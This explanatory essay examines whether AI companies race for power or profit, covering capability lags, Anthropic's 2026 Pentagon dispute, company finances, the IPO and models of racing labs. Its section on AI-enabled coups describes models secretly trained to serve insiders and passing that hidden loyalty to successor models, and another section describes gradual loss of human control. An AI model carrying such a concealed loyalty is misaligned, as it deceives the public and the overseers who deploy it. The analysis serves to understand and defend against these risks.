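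The same calculation applies on a smaller scale today. If progress is now twice as fast as before, a 93-day lag amounts to about six months of progress at the earlier pace. Stable lags in past years therefore don't rule out a much larger gap in capability later.

Rivals could also fall further behind if the leader stopped sharing its best model. They can pay to use public models in their own research, which greatly reduces the leader's advantage from those models, but a private model would speed up only its owner's research. Korinek and Vipra therefore suggested giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' best tools and encouraging companies to share research results, though they recognised that openness could conflict with safety.

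But faster research doesn't have to produce a permanent lead. If AI doubles the speed of research while each new advance takes twice as much work, progress continues at the old pace. Experiments may also have to wait for chips, no matter how many AI researchers a company can run. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists computing and data from real-world experiments as possible limits, and warns that others may become visible only once the current ones are gone. If computing is the limit, a rival with more chips could overtake a company with slightly better AI.

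Followers also have an easier job, because they know that what the leader has done is possible and can learn from its products, publications and former employees. If the leader's progress slowed, a rival three months behind could catch up soon afterwards. The leader would then keep only what it had gained while ahead, which could still be a great deal if it had used its lead to take control of something its rivals couldn't easily win back.

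## What power a leading AI company could gain beyond profit

Even a temporary lead could be worth more than any amount of revenue if a company used it to gain lasting influence over governments and economies. People who believe that AI companies are racing for power usually have something like this in mind. Their argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI can do much of the work that people now do for pay, and do it more cheaply.
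2. Companies and governments that control such AI need workers, customers and voters less.
3. Institutions mostly serve the people they need, so influence over them passes to whoever controls the AI.
4. A leading AI company can keep much of that influence for itself, despite its rivals, its suppliers and the state.

If all four are true, being first could be worth more to a company than anything customers would pay, and the company could rationally put winning the race ahead of serving its customers.

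The first premise isn't true yet. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, but more than half of American workers still didn't use AI regularly in the summer of 2026. According to Schneier on Security, integrating AI into businesses and governments will take years, if not decades. But a company that expects this change could start competing for the resulting power long before the change happens.

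The other premises are harder to judge, partly because people defend them in different ways. Three works from 2025 give the main defenses, which differ on whether anyone has to want power and who would end up with it.

### Living on AI as some states live on oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI with income from oil. Most governments tax what people earn, so they gain when people earn more. Suppose a school costs $1 million and raises its pupils' lifetime tax payments by $1.5 million. Even a government that cared only about revenue would build it. But a government funded by oil would gain no income from the school.

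Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to put every government in that position. In their account, companies automate junior jobs first and work upwards until they no longer need even exceptional people. Governments then get most of their revenue from taxing companies that make or use AI, and have little financial reason to educate anyone. Tax records would show whether this was happening. Corporate taxes supplied about 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about three quarters of Saudi Arabia's.

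The evidence from oil is mixed. The "resource curse" is the idea that countries rich in natural resources do worse in the long run. The economist Paul Krugman calls it "familiar though controversial" and says most discussion of it has concerned small or poor countries. Even autocracies with similar resources can treat people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think rulers such as Oman's spent more on welfare because they feared revolt.

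Norway did better still. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can break the curse, but they doubt that many countries could copy Norway.

Pensioners are another problem for the second premise. They pay less tax than workers, yet democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. People who lost their jobs to AI could still vote, so the curse would be much weaker wherever elections continued to decide who governs.

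The comparison with oil also suggests that governments, not companies, might end up with the power AI brings. American companies, several of them descended from Standard Oil, found and developed Saudi Arabia's oil. The Saudi government bought them out in stages and owned the whole business by 1980.

### Losing influence without anyone taking it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to seize power. They expect AI to compete with people in nearly every role, including making decisions, producing art and keeping people company. Each replacement may look sensible by itself. But governments and markets have served people partly because they depended on human participation, and each replacement weakens that incentive.

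Kulveit and colleagues expect companies across the economy to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Suppose a freight company replaces 10,000 drivers with driverless lorries and wants a law that opens more roads to them. It can spend some of the saved wages on lobbying and advertising, and the drivers' union, which would have fought the law, has lost most of its members. Once the law passes, other companies replace their drivers too and have more money for the next campaign. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping this process.

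The process could affect executives too. A manager who overrules an AI and gets worse results than her competitors will soon face pressure to stop overruling it. If everyone has to hand over decisions to stay competitive, even the company that wins the race might gain little power. This version therefore gives a company little reason to race, even though the public has reason to worry about it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people would keep their bargaining power in whatever work AI still couldn't do. Adoption also takes time, and the slower it is, the more chances voters would have to change the rules while they still had influence.

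### Seizing a state with few helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe something much more deliberate in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a government have always needed many helpers. Soldiers have to follow their orders, and officials have to keep the state running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this protection. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a small group could use it:

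- **Open loyalty.** A leader could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey that leader personally, even against the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** People inside an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If that model helped to build later ones, it could pass on the same hidden aim. A government might then install it throughout its armed forces without knowing.
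- **Exclusive access.** A few people could use a model far better than any available to others to plan a takeover, break into computer systems or design weapons.

A head of state is best placed to use open loyalty, while an AI company's leaders are better placed to use the other two. They would only have to wait for AI to replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires, not most workers.

A company's own staff are one of the main obstacles to anyone trying to seize power with its AI. Someone who wanted to hide a loyalty in a model today would have to get it past many researchers, any of whom could report it. That protection weakens as AI does more of the research. Rival developers also make a coup harder, since governments could use their models to detect and resist an attack. Davidson and his co-authors therefore suggest that armed forces buy AI from several developers and that outsiders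 test models for hidden loyalties. A three-month lead over rivals probably wouldn't be enough for a takeover unless AI had greatly sped up research.

### What a company would still need

A developer that sells AI to businesses still depends indirectly on ordinary customers. A bank that buys AI, for instance, earns money by lending to households. If those households lost their wages, the bank would lend less and have less to spend on AI. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could trade with one another and with rich owners, producing weapons or rockets instead of groceries. This is possible, but a developer would first have to survive the years when most of its money still came indirectly from ordinary people's spending.

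A leading AI company would also need chips, electricity and permission to build data centres. A government can cut off any of these within its own territory. Courts enforce the contracts that entitle a company to its income, and property law protects its machines. No AI company has an army like the one that allowed the East India Company to disregard the people it taxed.

Even if AI replaced most workers and they lost their bargaining power, competition among several developers selling equally good AI would keep any one of them from gaining much money or influence. The first three premises could therefore be true even if a race for power made no sense for an AI company.

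A company might race for power even if it thought success unlikely. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a future in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he treats it as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. If someone thinks she has a 1% chance of gaining power that she values at $10 trillion, that chance is worth $100 billion to her, more than the whole $90 billion prize in the earlier example. But nobody can measure either the probability or the value, and a slightly different guess would make the prize trivial or enormous. Ordinary shareholders also can't share political power as they share profits, so it matters a great deal who has voting control at a company such as Anthropic.

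Anthropic warns investors about some of these risks in the prospectus for its share sale, including that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Nolan reports that the prospectus also lists possible nationalization as a political risk. If that happened, the government would get whatever the company had won.

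### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government tried to force Anthropic, a leading AI company, to change its terms. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in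 surveillance.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He said the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised these concerns.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Agencies began blocking Claude immediately, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

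Hegseth used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so two courts have reached different conclusions:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one of the designations |
| April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case |
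| August 27 | Federal district court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and found that the government had unlawfully punished it for its speech |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

In the April decision, the appeals judges compared possible financial harm to one company with the danger of courts managing military technology during a conflict (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). In September, they ruled on a 2018 law with broader wording than the one Lin considered. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under this law even if the supplier intends no harm. They were concerned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*,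 2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforced its terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), she warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the department's demands and risking the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) takes a similar view and describes the law as a potentially coercive tool. (CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, which have an interest in limiting the government's power over its suppliers.)

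On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

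The dispute is good evidence against the fourth premise as things stood in 2026. The government could threaten a leading developer with billions of dollars in losses within a week, largely because it could buy similar models from other companies. Anthropic had little leverage over the military. Lin found that the company could not see the department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut one down, so it could enforce its restrictions only as contract terms.

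But the government also wanted Anthropic's models. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. News reports that Lin cites suggest that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April. The appeals court's majority also noted that the department could not keep using old versions of Claude forever, and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. If one company had been years ahead of its competitors, Hegseth couldn't have pointed to other vendors, and the government might have had to choose between accepting the company's terms and taking control of it.

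The case also suggests that the public should not always want the state to win. Autonomous weapons and AI mass surveillance would let a government do with few people what once took many soldiers and analysts. According to Davidson, the reluctance of such people to cooperate is one of the main protections against a coup. A company that refuses to supply AI for these uses can provide a similar protection, although nobody elected its executives to decide what an army may do. Hegseth made a similar complaint about "unelected tech executives".

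### Wanting power, fearing it and wanting money

A company can race because it wants power, because it fears what a rival would do with power, or because it wants profit. These motives can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose one company values its own victory at 100 and any rival's at zero, while another values its own victory at zero and any rival's at minus 100. In a race between three equal companies, extra speed that raises a company's chance of winning from a third to a half is worth about 17 to either of them, so they race equally hard.

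These motives lead to different choices if someone offers a reliable agreement under which nobody wins. A company that wants power would refuse because it would lose an expected gain of 33, while a company that fears its rivals would accept because it would escape an expected loss of 67. A company seeking profit would also refuse if its profit depended on winning, but it might accept an agreement that let everyone earn more. To tell the motives apart, we need to know what companies would give up if their rivals accepted the same limits, or what their leaders say in private.

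The best private evidence comes from the early emails of OpenAI's founders, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In 2016 Musk complained about the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Both expressed fear of a rival, though Altman was also seeking Musk's support for a new venture.

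By 2017 OpenAI's founders were worried about one another. In negotiations over a for-profit company, Musk wanted majority ownership and the post of chief executive. In September Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and they also asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk had said that his control would be temporary. Fear of someone else's power can lead a person to seek power too. Even if Musk only feared Google, he had a reason to want control, because it would let him decide how OpenAI responded.

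Money mattered too, since Brockman asked himself in private notes from the same period, which also came out in the lawsuit, what would take him to $1 billion. The documents show only what a few people wrote almost ten years ago, and both sides in the case have chosen extracts that help them. But the founders were already arguing in these documents about who would control AGI, years before OpenAI had a popular product, so it is hard to argue that they cared only about customers.

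When AI leaders explain their work publicly, they mostly stress their fear of other people's power. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei discusses the danger that authoritarian states will use AI to dominate others. He also names AI companies as a risk, while acknowledging that this is awkward for the head of one to say. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. This is closer to a test of motive, because someone who mainly feared the wrong developer winning could happily keep that promise. However, OpenAI would itself decide which rivals qualified.

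The Pentagon dispute also fits more than one motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Anthropic said that removing its limits would betray the purpose its founders created it for. A cynic might say that the refusal was good for its reputation with customers and staff. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier, which counts against Hegseth's reading because a company that wanted a hold over the military would have had good reason to keep it dependent.

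### Whether talk of power attracts investors

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the power of their technology for commercial reasons. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that promises of an AI paradise and warnings of an AI catastrophe are both hype, because both make AI seem far more capable than it is. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) argues that companies use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. This criticism is partly about power, since a company that helped write the rules could protect its market without making a better product.

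Hype is useful to companies that lose money and need to raise more. An investor who expects a developer to control half the economy will pay much more for its shares than one who expects it to earn $10 billion a year. Altman's 2015 email to Musk was partly a request for money and support, so even private talk about AGI can be a sales pitch.

But a sales pitch doesn't explain all of the evidence. Musk was OpenAI's most important donor when Sutskever and Brockman warned him about dictatorship, so they risked losing his money. Anthropic risked existing revenue by refusing the Pentagon's terms. A prospectus is weak evidence either way, because companies list frightening risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

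The prospect of dominating the economy by building AGI first can affect AI developers even if critics are right that it is imaginary. Investors who believe in it will fund the race, and a developer that tells them it only wants to sell useful software may find it harder to raise money.

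## What AI companies' spending and product releases show about their incentives

The OpenAI founders' emails were written before the company had a popular product. AI companies now have millions of customers, so their financial accounts and product releases are better evidence of their priorities, especially when only one of the two claims would explain what a company did.

### What three companies spent in 2025

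In February 2026, Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table shows the figures in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Customer compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other costs | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
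| Total costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai all spent more on compute for research than on compute for serving customers. Anthropic spent about one and a half times as much, MiniMax nearly four times and Z.ai about 20 times. But their customers paid more than it cost to run the models for them. Anthropic had $1.8 billion left after serving its customers and made a loss because it spent far more than that on research and staff.

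The ratios probably reflect the companies' sizes more than their motives. The cost of training doesn't depend on the number of customers, so a developer with few customers will have a high ratio. If Z.ai had served ten times as many customers at the same cost per customer, its research compute would have cost only about twice as much as its customer compute.

The Chinese figures come from documents that the companies published when they sold shares. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year, and it calls its estimates "somewhat speculative". Anthropic's later prospectus supports them fairly well. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from the prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, compared with the 40% implied by Epoch AI's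 figures.

### Anthropic's accounts in 2026

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Its adjusted operating profit was $1.62 billion, which leaves out several costs that don't use cash, such as paying staff in shares (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). With those costs included, the company made an operating loss of $693 million. Its net loss was about $80 billion, nearly all of it from revaluing notes that convert into shares. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, so by then Anthropic could pay for its research out of sales. In 2025 its revenue had covered less than half of its costs.

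Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 2 to add third-quarter results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that revenue rose to $17 billion from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, but a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million loss. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

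Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply, from more than 100% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to people disliking several versions of Claude Opus and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra, while others attribute it to the season. OpenAI's sales growth sped up over the same months. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links the rise of nearly 50% to demand for its newer models and business products. These accounts suggest that customers reward a better model within months, as we would expect if market pressures reward useful products. However, the evidence covers only one quarter at two companies, and both were still growing very fast.

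Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, according to Rijo, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tully examined $630 billion of these deals and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them, or about $441 billion.

These contracts make Anthropic more dependent on customers, because it has to pay for the machines whether or not it uses them. But they weaken the earlier test of whether a company cuts back when demand is lower than expected, because Anthropic may be unable to cut back for years even if it wants to.

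### Why research spending cannot settle the question

Suppose a company's first $4 billion of research would add $6 billion to later profits from customers, a fifth billion would add $1.1 billion, and a sixth would add $0.8 billion. A company that cares only about those profits will spend $5 billion, because the sixth billion would earn back less than it cost. Another company with the same prospects thinks each extra billion also improves its chance of winning a race, and values that improvement at $0.3 billion. It will spend $6 billion, because the sixth billion is worth $1.1 billion to it. The companies disagree only about whether to spend the sixth billion, and an outsider who sees their total spending can't tell how much either expected to earn from customers.

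Gan's paper on allocating compute gives a sense of what research could be worth to customers. It covers the same 18-month takeoff period as his model of racing labs, but has a single developer dividing its compute among customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. To decide where extra compute for safety should come from, Gan works out what customers would lose if it were taken from them or from capabilities research.

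Taking one percentage point of compute from customers reduces the services they receive over the 18 months by about 1.3%. Taking it from capability research reduces them by about 2.1%, because this delays both better models and the switch of research chips to serving customers once the research is finished. If those chips could not switch, the reduction would be about 1.2%. These figures apply when research has half of the compute and customers have about a third.

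Even a developer that cared only about its customers might therefore protect research first. But Gan counts the effects over five years and assumes that, by the end, models are good enough to make each unit of compute ten times as useful to customers. If progress were slower, customers would lose less from a cut to research. They would also lose less if research already had a much larger share, because losing one percentage point would then delay progress less.

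Automated research creates the same difficulty. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve AI. In the November amendment, Anthropic says that it may "imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If rivals automated their research first, Anthropic's products could fall behind and its customers could leave, so even a company that only wanted to sell useful software would have to automate its research too. The important question is whether a company would keep selling its best models once they could do its research.

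### Whether Anthropic turns customers away to do research

Gan calculates that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38% in 2025. Serving them also became much more profitable. On Epoch AI's figures, each dollar of customer compute brought in about $1.70 of revenue in 2025. In the first half of 2026, customer compute was at most $2.4 billion of an $8.9 billion compute bill, so each dollar brought in at least $6.80.

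This resembles the pattern described earlier for a race unconnected to usefulness. But the spending that didn't go to paying customers also covers free users and Anthropic's own use of its models. Research took more than half of the bill, though that share may be no larger than in 2025. By contrast, Gan cites estimates that research and development fell from about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025.

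There is more direct evidence that Anthropic has left some demand unmet. Anthropic says in the prospectus that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, and describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* mentions usage limits that frustrated many customers. Gan infers that Anthropic sells less than customers would buy to keep compute for research. If so, it values the last unit of compute it uses for research more than the revenue that unit would earn from customers. Gan adds that this value includes staying ahead of rivals.

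That inference is reasonable, but it depends on whether Anthropic could have obtained more compute. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $3 under a long contract and $5 at short notice, and a customer would pay $8 for it. The company should rent another chip at $5 an hour however much it values research, and it has to choose between serving the customer and doing research only if it can't rent one in time. Anthropic did rent $5 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter, and it may have used some of that compute to serve customers it would otherwise have turned away.

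Demand also grew faster than anyone could build data centres. Anthropic buys most of its compute under contracts signed years ahead, and a company whose revenue rises 14-fold in a year could run short of compute whatever its motives. The evidence for a race would be much stronger if the shortage ended and Anthropic still limited what customers could buy.

A company with too many customers could also raise its prices. One reason not to is that customers who leave may not come back. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that some companies were already reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models. Keeping prices down while rationing use gives up profit now for a larger share of the market later. Companies can compete for market share this way without seeking power over governments.

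Outsiders can't easily check how AI companies divide their compute. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move among research, customers and internal use, and it plans for the total rather than for each kind of work. Even its estimate that about 6% of research compute went to safety rests on rough labels for a single week.

Gan concludes from the same accounts that Anthropic should take extra compute for safety from research rather than from customers. In his main example, the chance of a catastrophe is 75% when safety research gets 5% of compute. Raising its share to about 15% at customers' expense lowers the risk to 58%, and doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51%. The developer in that example gives up less by taking the compute from customers, but once research has more than about 64% of compute, it gives up less by taking it from research.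 At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below 64% because the 73% includes free users and internal use. The risk figures rest on the same AI Futures Project judgements as his race model, but the 64% threshold doesn't depend on the starting level of risk.

### Losses and prices below cost

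OpenAI is losing much more money than Anthropic. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Revenue grew faster, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. These loss figures exclude $2.6 billion in stock-based pay.

OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss doesn't show that it sells below cost. With revenue of $10 billion, that loss implies total costs of $20.9 billion, whether serving customers cost $7 billion or $12 billion. If it cost $7 billion, customers more than paid for their own use, and the loss came from research and other spending. If it cost $12 billion, OpenAI was selling at a loss.

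Forrester said in mid-2026 that AI use was "still partially subsidized". This can be true even of a company like Anthropic, whose customers together cover the cost of serving them, because heavy users on a flat monthly fee may cost more than they pay. OpenAI also has a huge number of free users, and ads cover only part of the cost of serving them.

Selling below cost is also weak evidence of a race for power, since the aim may be an ordinary monopoly or just a large business. If cheaper open-weight models always stayed a few months behind, a company would have more reason to doubt that low prices could lead to a monopoly. OpenAI's subsidies would look more like part of a race for power if they continued after it became clear that revenue from customers would never make up for the losses.

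### Models that developers hold back

Claude Mythos is the best-known model that a developer has held back, and holding a model back could be a sign of either racing or caution. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack computer systems, limited a preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

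Safety explains most of this well. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. So Anthropic seems to have had a real danger to worry about. It also let outsiders use the model for a purpose consistent with its stated reason, and began selling something similar about two months later. A company that wanted to keep a secret advantage would have had little reason to announce the model.

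The restriction could still have helped Anthropic in the race. Protecting the public from hackers didn't require the company to stop using Mythos in its own work, so its researchers could have had a better tool than their rivals had for those two months. The restriction may also have been good publicity. A company short of compute also has a reason to limit access to a powerful model. These benefits don't show that Anthropic's safety concerns were insincere, because a company can do the right thing and gain from it.

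Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has delayed releases and limited early access so that safety measures keep pace with its models. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and how much the company would sacrifice for safety, perhaps to look like a normal business to investors. If he is right, investors can't reliably judge from the prospectus how long Anthropic might delay a future release.

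Two months is much less than the six-month gap that Dylan Patel suggested might open up if progress accelerated. A longer gap would not prove anything by itself, since more dangerous models may need more testing. But a developer that was mainly worried about safety would also limit what its own staff and AI agents could do with the model. If a developer instead delayed a release for months while using the model as heavily as possible to build the next one, the delay would look much more like an attempt to get ahead. Developers could settle some of these doubts by publishing when they began using each model internally, how much compute they gave it, and which safety problem they had to fix before release.

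### Whether investors can slow the race

Shareholders can usually vote against managers who waste their money, but Anthropic's have little power to do so. Anthropic gave a single special share, with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, to a company set up by its seven founders. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Neither the founders' share nor the trust's shares carry a right to profits. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

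This arrangement could protect customers and the public from investors who want quick profits. In the earlier example of a $5 precaution that prevents $50 of harm to other people, the founders could pay for the precaution even if every other shareholder objected. But they could also keep racing when every other shareholder wanted them to stop, so their voting control isn't enough to predict what they will choose.

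Investors can still withhold money or pay less for the shares, and in autumn 2026 they valued Anthropic lower than it might have hoped. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reports that people had talked of $2 trillion only weeks before the company set its price range on November 10, during a sell-off in AI shares. The $1.4 trillion includes shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, for instance to employees. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) counts only the shares that would exist after the sale and puts the value at about $1 trillion at the top of the range.

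The sell-off did not stop Anthropic from raising money. It sold its shares at $83, above the range, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price then moved a lot in a short time:

| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| Price at the initial sale | $83.00 |
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 |
| November 19, close | just over $97 |
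| November 24, close | $81.91 |
| December 4, close | $91.88 |

Anthropic was briefly valued at more than $2 trillion when its shares first traded (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares lost some of that gain by the end of the day but still closed 17% above the IPO price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They later fell below the $83 IPO price (Faridi (2026), *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). On December 4 they rose 11%, and EconoTimes (2026) gives that day's closing price in *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*.

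At that price Anthropic was worth roughly $1.6 trillion on the wider count, about 500 times its annualized adjusted operating profit for the first half of 2026. Investors were therefore paying almost entirely for profits they expected later. The price doesn't show whether they expected those profits to come from millions of satisfied customers or from a lead that nobody else could match.

A company also keeps the money it has already raised when its share price falls. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the sale, so it now has roughly $200 billion. That is less than a quarter of what it has promised to spend on compute and infrastructure. The company can ignore nervous investors for a while, but eventually it will need either much more revenue from customers or more money from investors. It is too soon to know if the autumn's losses will change how much it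 spends.

Some investors also have reasons to want a race. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that AI chip suppliers planned to put $26 billion into Anthropic's share sale. A supplier can lose money on the shares and still gain if Anthropic spends more on its chips, so it is unlikely to press the company to spend less.

Large funds are in a different position. Axios expected most big institutional investors to hold shares in all the leading AI companies. In the earlier contest, three companies each spent $20 billion competing for a $90 billion prize. A fund that owned an equal part of all three would get the same share of the prize whoever won, so most of the combined $60 billion would be wasted from its point of view. It would prefer them all to spend less, unless the research also made their products more valuable. But a fund that wanted Anthropic to slow down would have to persuade the founders,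 because it couldn't outvote them.

OpenAI is already under pressure to earn more. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October the company put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. It has been expanding its sales to businesses, which now provide more than half of its revenue, and its advertising, which Sam Altman once called a "last resort." Advertising can reward a company more for holding users' attention than for being useful, so pressure from investors to raise revenue can make a company focus more on customers without making its products more useful.

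Forrester expects investors' scrutiny to push Anthropic's prices closer to the cost of providing its services. That would test demand more clearly than current prices do. If many customers leave, Anthropic will have to spend less on research or ask investors to fund more of it.

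## Whether less competition or more cooperation would serve the public better

Anthropic's shareholders can't outvote its founders, so anyone who wants to change what AI companies race for needs a method other than shareholder votes. There are four main proposals. Having fewer rivals would reduce what each company gains by getting ahead. An agreed limit on how fast companies develop AI would stop them from gaining by going faster. Publishing research would prevent any company from gaining a lead through a discovery. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would make carelessness cost them money.

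Gan tried changes that resemble all four in his model of labs racing through the period when AI takes over AI research:

| Situation | Compute each lab spends on research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four labs race | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| One of three labs almost stops its research | 35% at each of the other two | 57% |
| Three labs race, but spend 25% of compute on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
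| Three labs race, but each counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| Three labs follow a common rule, or publish every finding at once | 0.06% | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption, so the order of the rows is more informative than the exact percentages. The table also leaves out what each change would do to prices and products.

### Fewer rivals

A lab with fewer rivals has fewer competitors to take the prize from and bears more of the danger it creates. In Gan's model, a lab with one rival will wait another month if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by at least 5%. With two rivals the cut has to be at least 8.3%, and with three, 10.6%. By the same formula, a lab with no rivals would wait for a cut of only 0.25%, as would three labs under a common rule.

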